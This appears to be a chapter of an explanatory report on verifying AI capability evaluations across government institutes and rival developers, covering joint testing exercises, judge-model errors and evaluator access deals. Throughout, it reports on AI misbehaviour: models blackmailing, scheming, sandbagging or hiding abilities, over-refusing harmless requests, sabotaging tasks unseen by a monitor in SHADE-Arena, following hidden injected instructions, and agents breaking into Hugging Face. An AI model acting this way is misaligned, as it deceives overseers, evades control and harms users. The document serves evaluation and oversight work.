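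*The politics of verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) concludes that the negotiations changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance, but also showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so this verdict is not fully independent. Viktor Mikhailov, who headed the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. Relations between the two countries were improving rapidly anyway, so it is hard to say how much the experiment contributed to the treaties' approval. Its effect on the technical dispute is clearer, because the existing formulas had passed a test on an explosion that both sides measured.

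### Finding a reference case for AI models

When two AI evaluators disagree, they can look for a reference case that both can measure. Both should be able to verify the answer for themselves, and the case should resemble the models in dispute. A tiny model with a known score would be a poor reference for a frontier model, much as a 10-ton charge was a poor reference for a 150-kiloton test.

A third party could test both institutes by training a model to solve certain hacking tasks only when the prompt contains a password, and recording how many it solves with the password. Each institute would then try to bring out the ability without knowing the password. If the model solves 80% of the tasks with the password, and one institute gets it to solve 75% while the other gets 30%, the second institute's methods are failing to bring out much of the ability. The test would show how well each institute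 elicits this kind of hidden ability, though a model that hides its abilities for other reasons may be harder to expose.

Evaluators can also use a slow, direct measurement to calibrate a quick one, as the 1988 experiment used CORRTEX to calibrate seismology. For a set of biology questions, the direct measurement could be a laboratory trial with human participants. If the trial and the questions cover the same skills and use the same models, evaluators can estimate how much a model with a given score changes what people can do. They would need several trials to fit a formula like the one for yield, because a single trial cannot show how quickly the real effect grows as scores rise.

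The comparison with nuclear tests is limited because an explosion has one yield, whichever instrument measures it, while a model's performance depends on its tools, memory and computing budget. GPT-6 Astra's much larger gain from OpenAI's memory features suggests that the correction may also change from one model to the next. Evaluators would have to recalibrate for new generations of models much more often than seismologists do for a test site, where the rock hardly changes.

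Constant errors are also easier to exploit. A developer may know how to elicit its model's capabilities better than the evaluator does, and so may know that the official score is too low. A model that recognises a test could produce the same kind of error without its developer's knowledge. The calculation that made repeated Soviet cheating look so unlikely would not apply here, because every run could be wrong in the same direction.

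A developer can also change a model after the test by training it further, removing safeguards or connecting it to new tools, whereas the yield of a past explosion is fixed. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can show whether someone has altered them, but not whether someone has added better tools. Two rival governments could therefore agree on a model's score and still have to decide separately which changes require a new test.

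## Running the same tests at several institutes

When two governments disagree about a model, each may suspect that the other tested it badly. The simplest check is for both to run the same test. If the scores match, the governments can argue about what the score means. If not, someone has to find the cause, which is often an undocumented detail.

An international network of government AI institutes held three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and the American and British institutes have also worked together on models from particular companies. The institutes used most of this work to learn how to test. Very little of it measured dangerous capabilities, and scores from several institutes' own runs were published side by side only for the first exercise.

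### Writing the test down

Before anyone runs the full test, the institutes should agree on every choice in the table.

| Choice | What to fix |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, any compression of its weights, and the servers it runs on |
| Tasks | The same files, with the same corrections to faulty tasks |
| Prompts | The full wording, including worked examples and any instruction to reason step by step |
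| Sampling | The temperature, which sets how random the model's choice of words is, and related settings |
| Attempts | The number of tries at each task, and whether the score is the average or the best |
| Tools and limits | The harness, the tools, internet access, and the maximum length of each answer and of the whole run |
| Scoring | How the software finds the answer, or which judge model and prompt to use, and what to do with unclear cases |

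The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a result. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). One institute could therefore honestly report a 20% success rate based on single attempts while another reports 89% based on ten.

Each institute then runs a small pilot on the same few tasks, and runs it twice. The repeat shows how much the score moves by chance, which tells the institutes how large a gap between them deserves an investigation. Suppose they each make *k* attempts at *N* tasks, and the model's chance of solving task *i* is pᵢ. If their set-ups are identical, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

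√[2 × (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (N × k)]

With 80 tasks and an average of 0.1 for pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the standard error of the gap between two institutes' scores is 5 percentage points for one attempt per task and 1.6 points for ten. A gap of 8 points would be unremarkable with one attempt per task, but with ten it would almost certainly mean that the set-ups differ.

After the pilot, the institutes should compare transcripts (the full records of what the model wrote and did) before they compare scores. People who see the scores first will tend to look for mistakes in the lowest one and stop looking once the numbers match. Matching scores can also hide two mistakes that cancel out.

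### A bug and a choice in the 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first exercise in October and November 2024. They tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on public tests of school mathematics (GSM8K) and reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0). Their specialists met every week and recorded their settings, but the results, published that November, still differed (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

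| Institute | Maths score | Reading score | How the institute prompted the model on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The model got 10.1% of the maths questions wrong in Singapore's first result and 3.6% wrong in the American one, although both institutes had given it the same eight worked examples. The test has 1,319 questions, so the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, and chance cannot explain a gap of 6.5 points. The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together, and found that their software extracted the final answers differently and allowed the model different amounts of space for its reasoning. A model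 that runs out of space before stating its answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning is correct.

After the correction, the largest gap was 1.6 points, or about 21 questions. That is roughly two standard errors, so it may be due to chance or to the British institute's apparently different worked examples. A list of the questions on which the two runs disagreed would help show which. Singapore's was the only maths score that the network reported as corrected. The network was probably right to look hardest at the outlier, but this check could have missed a fault shared by the American and British software.

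Scores on the reading test differed because the institutes had deliberately prompted the model differently, to see how much it mattered. The Americans had spent extra time improving their prompt, and their score was 9.4 points above the British one. Debugging would not close that gap, because each institute had correctly carried out its own plan. No one can tell how much of the gain came from the step-by-step reasoning and how much from the detailed instructions, since the Americans changed both.

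The network concluded that small differences in method can have a large impact. The institutes could replace the maths result with a corrected one, but for the reading test it was better to report the range of scores and the prompts that produced it, because no single prompt suits every purpose. The network also suggested that institutes register their methods before testing and agree on how to report negative results.

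### When one institute runs the tests

The next two exercises were much larger but involved less repetition.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US, UK, Singapore, with advice from other members | Singapore, Japan, UK, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, with some American input | Singapore, UK, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
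| Models under test | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking |
| Tasks | Maths, reading, and general knowledge in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |
| Size | 1,319 maths questions and a larger reading test | Up to 699 prompts per language, run once; about 130,800 hacking samples | 156 tasks per language, run once; 119 hacking tasks, ten attempts each |
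| Who ran the tests | All three for maths and reading, only the US for general knowledge | Singapore for all languages, Japan and Australia again for one each; UK for hacking | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

In the multilingual exercise of February 2025, the institutes tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. Singapore ran the prompts, and experts in each country scored the answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average, and usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English.

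Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin, with small differences in the computing set-up, to see whether those differences mattered. This part of the exercise was closest to the pilot, but the published report doesn't show the repeated scores alongside Singapore's, so readers can compare results across languages and models but not across testers.

The scorers also differed. More than 80% of the mismatches between English and another language arose because the model answered differently in the two languages, and most of the rest because people judged similar answers differently. One model described ways to disable copyright protection in similar terms in English and French, but only the English scorer thought the answer too vague to act on. In South Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

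The institutes agreed on their prompts for the hacking tests at the start, which they had not done in the pilot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with saving time on reconciling results. But only the British institute ran these tests, so the exercise did not show whether a second institute would have gotten the same scores.

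The network released the third exercise at its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). It covered agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of fraud and data-leak task. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In the second, the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent opened contained hidden malicious instructions. In the third, the request was harmless but vague or risky enough that the agent could leak data by accident.

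An agent passed a task if it behaved safely. Model A, a large model with private weights, passed about 57% of tasks in its best language and averaged about 46% across languages. Model B, a smaller model with open weights, passed about 35% in its best language and averaged about 23%. With 156 tasks and a single run, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about eight points either way, which makes many of the differences between languages too small to distinguish from chance.

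The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. An agent failed a harmless task if it could not use the tools, and could pass a task with hidden instructions because it did not understand those instructions. The Canadian team noticed that in Farsi the agents often started a harmful task but could not finish it. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

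Singapore ran these tests too, but several countries checked its scoring of the English runs. Their sections of the report allow a rough comparison, and the table shows the pass rates the Japanese and Australian teams give for the same English tasks.

| English tasks | Number | Model A: Japan / Australia | Model B: Japan / Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, fraud | 64 | 58% / 56% | 44% / 44% |
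| Harmful request, data leak | 29 | 31% / 34% | 10% / 10% |
| Hidden instructions, fraud | 13 | 31% / 31% | 15% / 23% |
| Hidden instructions, data leak | 25 | 84% / 84% | 4% / 4% |
| Harmless but risky request | 25 | 68% / 72% | 28% / 12% |

Most of the gaps are a difference of one task. The exception is Model B on harmless requests, where the Japanese figure is equivalent to seven passes and the Australian figure to three. The Australian team attributed Model B's low score mainly to runs in which the model stopped partway or failed to use a tool properly, and scorers most need a written rule for such runs. The comparison probably understates the disagreement, because opposite differences within a row cancel out and some of the English figures may come from Singapore's original labels.

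### Judge models against human scorers

Human scorers cost too much for large tests, so the institutes also measured how far judge models could replace them. In the multilingual exercise, the judge model's scores differed from the human scores most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). The judge model typically accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

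A low rate of disagreement can hide a serious weakness. The Japanese team published a full comparison for 400 answers from each model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, the judge also rejected | 41 | 11 |
| Of these, the judge accepted | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |

The judge's verdict on whether an answer was acceptable matched the human scorers' in 90% of cases for Model 1 and 95% for Model 2. Agreement was this high because most answers were acceptable, but the judge missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable ones. The scorers could also see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have inflated the agreement.

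For the agent exercise, the network used two judge models and kept their verdicts off the human scorers' main worksheet. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judges disagreed with the human scorers about 23% and 28% of the time on average. Across languages, the rates ranged from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. An agent's run is harder to score than a single answer because the judge has to follow a series of actions. In one case, a judge treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In others, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People scored these runs as failures, but some judges scored them as passes.

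The Australian team reports much higher rates for one judge in Mandarin, 45% on fraud and 65% on data leaks. It appears to have counted runs that the human scorers marked as impossible to assess, while the main analysis left them out. This choice changed the judge's measured quality, much as the answer-extraction software changed the maths score in the pilot.

Judge models were usually too lenient, but an institute can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. On the 25 harmless but risky English tasks, the Japanese team passed Model A 68% of the time and Model B 28%. A judge model passed them 68% and 72% of the time, which reverses their order. On the 25 data-leak tasks with hidden instructions, the same judge was far too strict with Model A, passing it 28% of the time when people passed it 84%. Two institutes using this judge would agree with each other, but both could pick the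 wrong model as safer.

Institutes that use a judge should have people score a random sample of runs for each model and type of task, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They should report how many bad answers the judge missed as well as how often it agreed with the human scorers. Two people should also score part of the sample independently. If those two disagree on 20% of cases, the scoring rules need work before disagreements with the judge can be counted as its errors.

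### Changing the settings in the hacking tests

The hacking tests of July 2025 came closer to the capabilities that governments worry about. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, called E and F, on 40 professional-level challenges from a set named Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They began from the same settings, and each institute then changed different ones. In the comparison of prompts, the unmodified prompt gave these success rates:

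| | Cybench | Intercode |
|---|---|---|
| Model E | 10.5% | 67.5% |
| Model F | 8.2% | 56.5% |

Most of the changes made little difference. In a statistical analysis of all the runs, changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. When an institute took away the tool for running Python programs, the agents ran Python from the command line. Raising the limit on how much text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) produced almost no extra successes.

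The changes were smaller than in the pilot, which may be why the results seem to contradict it. The Americans had worked to improve their reading prompt, while the hacking tests compared a few variations on a standard one. The models also solved so few Cybench tasks that a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. Seah and colleagues warn that a token limit could matter much more for stronger models. An institute testing a 2026 model shouldn't rely on these results to decide which settings it can ignore.

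One setting, temperature, did affect the results. Model E's success rate fell at high temperatures, while Model F's barely changed. Model F had additional limits on its choice of words, which probably dampened the effect, so the same temperature did not produce the same amount of randomness in both models. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, and the British institute's summary repeats the mistake. An institute that relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model, which is a good reason to publish the underlying runs with a joint report.

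Repeating the tasks ten times showed that a single attempt is unreliable. Model F solved some attempts and failed others on 57% of the Intercode tasks, and Model E did so on 49%. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five may be enough for a pilot of this kind.

The transcripts also revealed faults in the test. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and neither model solved it. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The problems did not cause all of those failures, and a better agent might have worked around many of the problems. But every institute that used the same files would have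 had the same faults in its test, so agreement between their scores would not have exposed them.

The report combines the institutes' results and gives no separate scores for the runs with common settings. Those scores would have shown how closely three institutes can agree on an agent test when they try to do everything the same way. Publishing such scores in a future exercise would take little extra work.

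### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The American and British institutes had already tested two models together for dangerous capabilities in late 2024, with access before release. The models were Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December. The institutes tested both models on hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. They compared each model with earlier ones and published a joint report on each.

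The institutes did much of the testing separately. For hacking, the American institute used 40 public challenges, while the British institute used 47, some public and some private, and sorted them by difficulty. The table gives the British results for the level called "cybersecurity apprentice".

| Model and tester | Success rate | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US | 32.5% | 35% |
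| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, UK | 36% | 29% |
| o1, US | 45% | 35% |
| o1, UK | 36% | 46% |

Both times, one institute placed the new model ahead of the best comparison model and the other placed it behind. The differences are too small to show that the institutes disagreed. In the American test, Claude trailed by one challenge out of 40, and o1 led by four. The institutes also used different tasks, so even a large gap would not have shown that either had made a mistake.

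The institutes ran parallel evaluations and published them together, which gave them wider coverage than a single test. They could also have made their results comparable by running the same ten or fifteen challenges with the same harness and keeping the rest separate. Differences on the shared challenges would then have suggested an effect of the testers' methods, while differences on the rest would have suggested an effect of the choice of tasks.

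Joint government testing continued in 2025 and 2026, although most of the published work was of other kinds. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described how the American and British centres had looked for weaknesses in their safeguards. The American centre searched an OpenAI agent for security flaws, while the British centre tried to get past OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. The two centres' joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 followed in 2026.

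The American role in the network's published exercises had shrunk by then. The US institute helped lead the pilot and contributed analysis to the second exercise, but the third does not list it as a participant. The hacking tests in the third exercise did, however, use the US institute's version of Cybench.

### Starting with harmless tests

The network's exercises mainly improved testing methods. The British institute says the main purpose of the agent exercise was to understand those methods. Disagreement clearly narrowed only on the pilot's maths test, where the gap between institutes fell from 6.5 points to 1.6, but school mathematics was not a capability anyone feared. None of the three reports records what the institutes believed about a model's dangerous capabilities before and after the work.

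The methods improved from one exercise to the next. After the pilot, the institutes agreed in advance on prompts for the hacking tests. After the multilingual exercise, they added a second judge model and moved the judges' verdicts out of the scorers' view. These changes should make later estimates more reliable, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

A critic could say that the institutes focused on the topics they had least reason to disagree about. For the pilot, they chose two tests they knew were probably saturated, and none of the three exercises covered biological or chemical weapons. The fraud and data-leak tasks measured whether an agent would behave safely, not the most it could do for a skilled criminal. Governments may also cite such work as evidence of cooperation on AI safety while the harder comparisons remain undone.

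The institutes had good reasons to begin with an easy maths test. They found the fault in it by sharing code, answers and transcripts, and they could publish what they found. Transcripts of a model helping with a biological weapon could be dangerous to share, and private hacking tasks lose their value if they leak. An easy test also makes faults in the set-up easier to spot. When a model should get nearly everything right, a score of 89.9% suggests such a fault, while on a hard test the institutes might mistake the same fault for a weakness in the model. And if institutes cannot reproduce each other's results in school mathematics, they have little reason to trust a comparison of hacking skills.

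That argument is stronger for a first exercise than for a third. A maths test with short answers cannot reveal broken test machines, agents that give up early or runs that exhaust their token limit. The institutes discovered those problems only when they tested agents on long tasks. The stronger systems of 2026 add other problems, such as cheating and recognising when they are being tested, which a weak model may never show.

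Before running sensitive tests, such as those for biological weapons, the institutes can practise on harmless tasks that resemble them in length, tools and difficulty. Examples are repairing a large program and breaking into a retired test network. If several institutes run a current model on these tasks and their scores differ by no more than chance would explain, two or three with suitable security clearance can apply the same procedure to the disputed capability. Each should first write down its estimate of that capability, so that they can tell afterwards whether the shared test changed anyone's mind.

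## Letting rivals and outsiders test a developer's models: access and publication

The government institutes could download Llama 3.1 405B and test it as often as they liked. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable models on their own servers, so outsiders need the developer's permission to test one before release or with its filters off. The developer can attach conditions, including limits on what the outsiders may publish.

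Rival developers and independent evaluators have both negotiated access of this kind. A rival knows how to test frontier models but may profit from a bad result. An independent evaluator has less to gain from one, but may need the developer to invite it back. In either case the parties should settle these terms before testing starts:

| Term | What to settle | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
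| Model version | Whether the tester gets the released model, an unreleased one, or copies saved during training | The developer is already using a more capable model than the one under test |
| Safeguards | Which filters the developer switches off, and whether it supplies a version trained not to refuse | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |
| Reasoning text | Whether the tester can read the model's private reasoning, and whether the harness keeps it between turns | The tester cannot tell a mistake from deliberate underperformance, or the model scores too low |
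| Data retention | Who keeps the prompts and answers, and for how long | Private tasks leak, or a rival trains on the model's answers |
| Time | The number of days, the computing budget, and what happens if access arrives late | The tester runs out of time before finding the best set-up |
| Correction of errors | How long the developer has to point out mistakes, and who decides whether they are mistakes | The developer ends up negotiating the conclusions |
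| Publication | Who may publish, by what date, and what the developer may remove | Unwelcome findings stay private |

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran most of the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). OpenAI (2025) tested those two Claude models and compared them with the same four OpenAI models.

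All six models were already on sale. Each company tested the other's models through the public API, the interface that outside programmers use, and each relaxed some of the filters outside its own models. They exchanged results to catch misunderstandings, then published both reports on 27 August. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

Most of the tests measured a model's tendencies, such as whether it would help with a crime, flatter a deluded user or blackmail someone when it had the chance. They did not measure the most damage it could do.

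Anthropic's largest test used an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained not to refuse requests. The auditor started from 250 written prompts, played the user and created the setting, including fake files and tools. Claude Opus 4 also scored the resulting conversations, about 1,000 of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones, usually without information about which model was being tested. Anthropic considers the absolute scores meaningless, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of prompts, but thinks clear differences between models are generally real.

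OpenAI's tests were narrower. In one, the model held a secret password and an attacker tried to talk it into revealing it. In another, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and put each to the model in about 20 disguises, such as a translation or a rephrasing in the past tense. It also tested how often models invented facts, and ran 13 scenarios built by the non-profit Apollo Research to see whether models would scheme, for example by lying or deliberately underperforming. The average scheming rate was below 25% for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

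Each company found that some of the other's models did better than its own. Anthropic concluded that o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best public models on most of its tests, and that only o3, of the six models, did not struggle with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). OpenAI found that the Claude models were best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, slightly ahead of o3.

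These findings are more persuasive than the criticisms because they run against the testers' commercial interests. But OpenAI's finding is weaker than it looks, because the test was probably harder for OpenAI's models than for Claude. OpenAI's staff had designed it to probe their own models, and had written those prompts by attacking particular models and finding what worked.

### Where the two sets of results overlap

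The companies chose different tests, but three kinds of behaviour appear in both reports.

| Behaviour | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing; Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the easiest to trick; o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above Claude |
| Refusing to answer | o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of conversations, against under 1% for Sonnet 4 | Claude models refused as many as 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy |
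| Scheming | o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1% | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates; o4-mini did worse |

The two companies' results agree most on harmful requests. Using different tests and different graders, both found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the weakest of the six models, and OpenAI had no reason to want that result. The ranking of o3 is less certain. When Anthropic used a second auditor, which chose its own approach and held many short conversations, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

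The companies' findings on refusals seem to contradict each other because the companies counted different things. Anthropic counted refusals of low-risk requests, often about computer security, while OpenAI counted refusals to answer hard factual questions. A model that declines to guess will look overcautious by OpenAI's count but may still readily help with low-risk security tasks, such as fixing a firewall.

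The two sets of scheming results rank o3 and o4-mini in opposite orders. The scenarios were different, and Anthropic had to modify its blackmail test before either model could take it. Anthropic treats such results as proof that a model will sometimes behave this way, not as a measure of how often it would. On that reading, the rankings do not conflict, but neither shows which model is safer.

The two reports sometimes tested the same Claude model with different settings. OpenAI usually left Claude's reasoning mode on, while Anthropic kept it off in its main audit. OpenAI found that Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on, so a reader who combines the two reports may be combining results for models that behave differently.

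### Why Anthropic declined a precise comparison

Anthropic gave three reasons for offering only broad impressions of how the companies' models compared. It had more access to its own models and more experience with them. It had built its tools for Claude. And it had no access to the private reasoning text of OpenAI's models, so it could not use tests that require that text. OpenAI also declined to make exact comparisons, for similar reasons.

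Tool use caused problems in the main audit, where Anthropic's harness passed commands to the models as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own tool-calling system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations, often announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. Anthropic thinks these problems did not much affect its results on misuse and sycophancy, but make the more complex scenarios hard to interpret.

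The effect was larger in SHADE-Arena, the one major test in the exchange that measured something close to a dangerous capability. In it, a model has to finish an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one, without a monitoring model noticing. Claude models succeeded at the sabotage much more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of the gap to its own software, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns, as ARC Prize's harness would a year later. The raw scores may therefore understate how well OpenAI's models can sabotage a project.

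OpenAI's grader had the opposite bias. It often marked an answer as a failure when the model steered the user towards something harmless instead of refusing. In one case, a landlord who despised babies and disabled people asked how to turn away tenants politely. Opus 4 replied with a list of lawful criteria, such as credit history, and the grader scored this as a successful attack. The grader made this kind of mistake more often with Claude models. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that these mistakes explained most of the apparent lead of o3 and o4-mini.

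To their credit, both companies found these faults in their own tests and published them, but nobody else can tell whether they found them all. In a future exchange, each company could supply the harness for its own models and rescore a random sample of the other's transcripts.

The exchange therefore shows that two competitors can test each other's models and publish unflattering results about their own. It is poor evidence of whether they could agree about a model's ability to break into networks or help make a weapon, because they barely tested for either. Neither company published its expectations beforehand, so we also can't tell whether their views moved closer.

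Anthropic expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its testing because they take a lot of organising and often require expertise in unfamiliar models. It preferred to publish its tests for anyone to use. Publishing reaches more testers, but published tasks can leak into training data, as the SWE-bench audit found.

### The agreement that the companies nearly reached

Access that depends on goodwill can end quickly. Earlier in the month the reports came out, Anthropic had blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. In 2026 the companies discussed a contract, which would make it harder for either side to withdraw.

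The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks between the two companies on 21 September. The fullest summary, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* from the Korean broadcaster SBS, reports that the companies and their lawyers were working early in the year to finish a legally binding agreement. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. The draft excluded unreleased models, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻.

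Other outlets gave different accounts of the same story. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as ongoing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, claimed that the companies had "quietly killed" the deal once it reached the contract stage.

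The two companies came close to a deal early in 2026, but no signed contract or test results from one appear to have become public by December. According to a person familiar with the talks, it was unclear whether the companies had finalized the agreement before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Both companies declined to comment.

Neither company has given a reason, and nobody with knowledge of the talks has publicly blamed antitrust law. It is still a plausible reason, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worried that this kind of cooperation between leading developers might break antitrust law. Paying subscribers filed an antitrust suit on 20 September, after he and other executives spoke in favour of slowing AI development together, but that was months after the talks.

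The draft also left a large gap by not covering unreleased models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so Anthropic could not have tested it even under a signed agreement. Elon Musk suggested in September that rival laboratories test each other's models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic instead backed independent evaluators who would work inside the companies.

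### What the companies promised, and what they asked for

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators should have access similar to employees' and should publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the access, and days later the company said evaluators should have "editorial independence". Later that month, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

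As late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who knew of the talks and were cited in the Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report from October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work, and preventing anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

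Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that familiar evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

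These replies are consistent with much of what Reuters described. Information that a company regards as a trade secret, such as how it trains a model, may also be the best evidence of how dangerous the model is. A company that decides what counts as confidential can remove a lot from a report even without the right to approve it.

An evaluator may also soften a report even when no clause requires it. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI over six days instead of the planned two. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI also redacted some non-public information, but the evaluators said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They acknowledged that they had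 worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

### What they had agreed by December 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

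METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it still needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it may relax this requirement after the review.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and two groups that study how models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports.

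| Term | Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic, second tier | Anthropic, third tier (METR) | OpenAI pilot (Apollo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | What a narrow investigation needs | More information | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some researchers |
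| Company approval to publish | Required | Not required | Not required | Limited to findings that rest on conversations with staff |
| Redactions | Covered by the approval | Evaluator can dispute them publicly | Evaluator can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an offhand remark that turns out to be wrong, but it also lets the company hold back testimony that no document supports. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

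thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. He is right on the wording. OpenAI gives assessors some of its researchers' resources, "based on what each evaluation needs", and an employee-like arrangement would let them look for problems that nobody had thought to put in the plan. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still widen the access.

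### How one disagreement became public

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, after analysing internal data and interviewing staff over about 11 weeks. The reports came from an earlier arrangement, not from the embedded team, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

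In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

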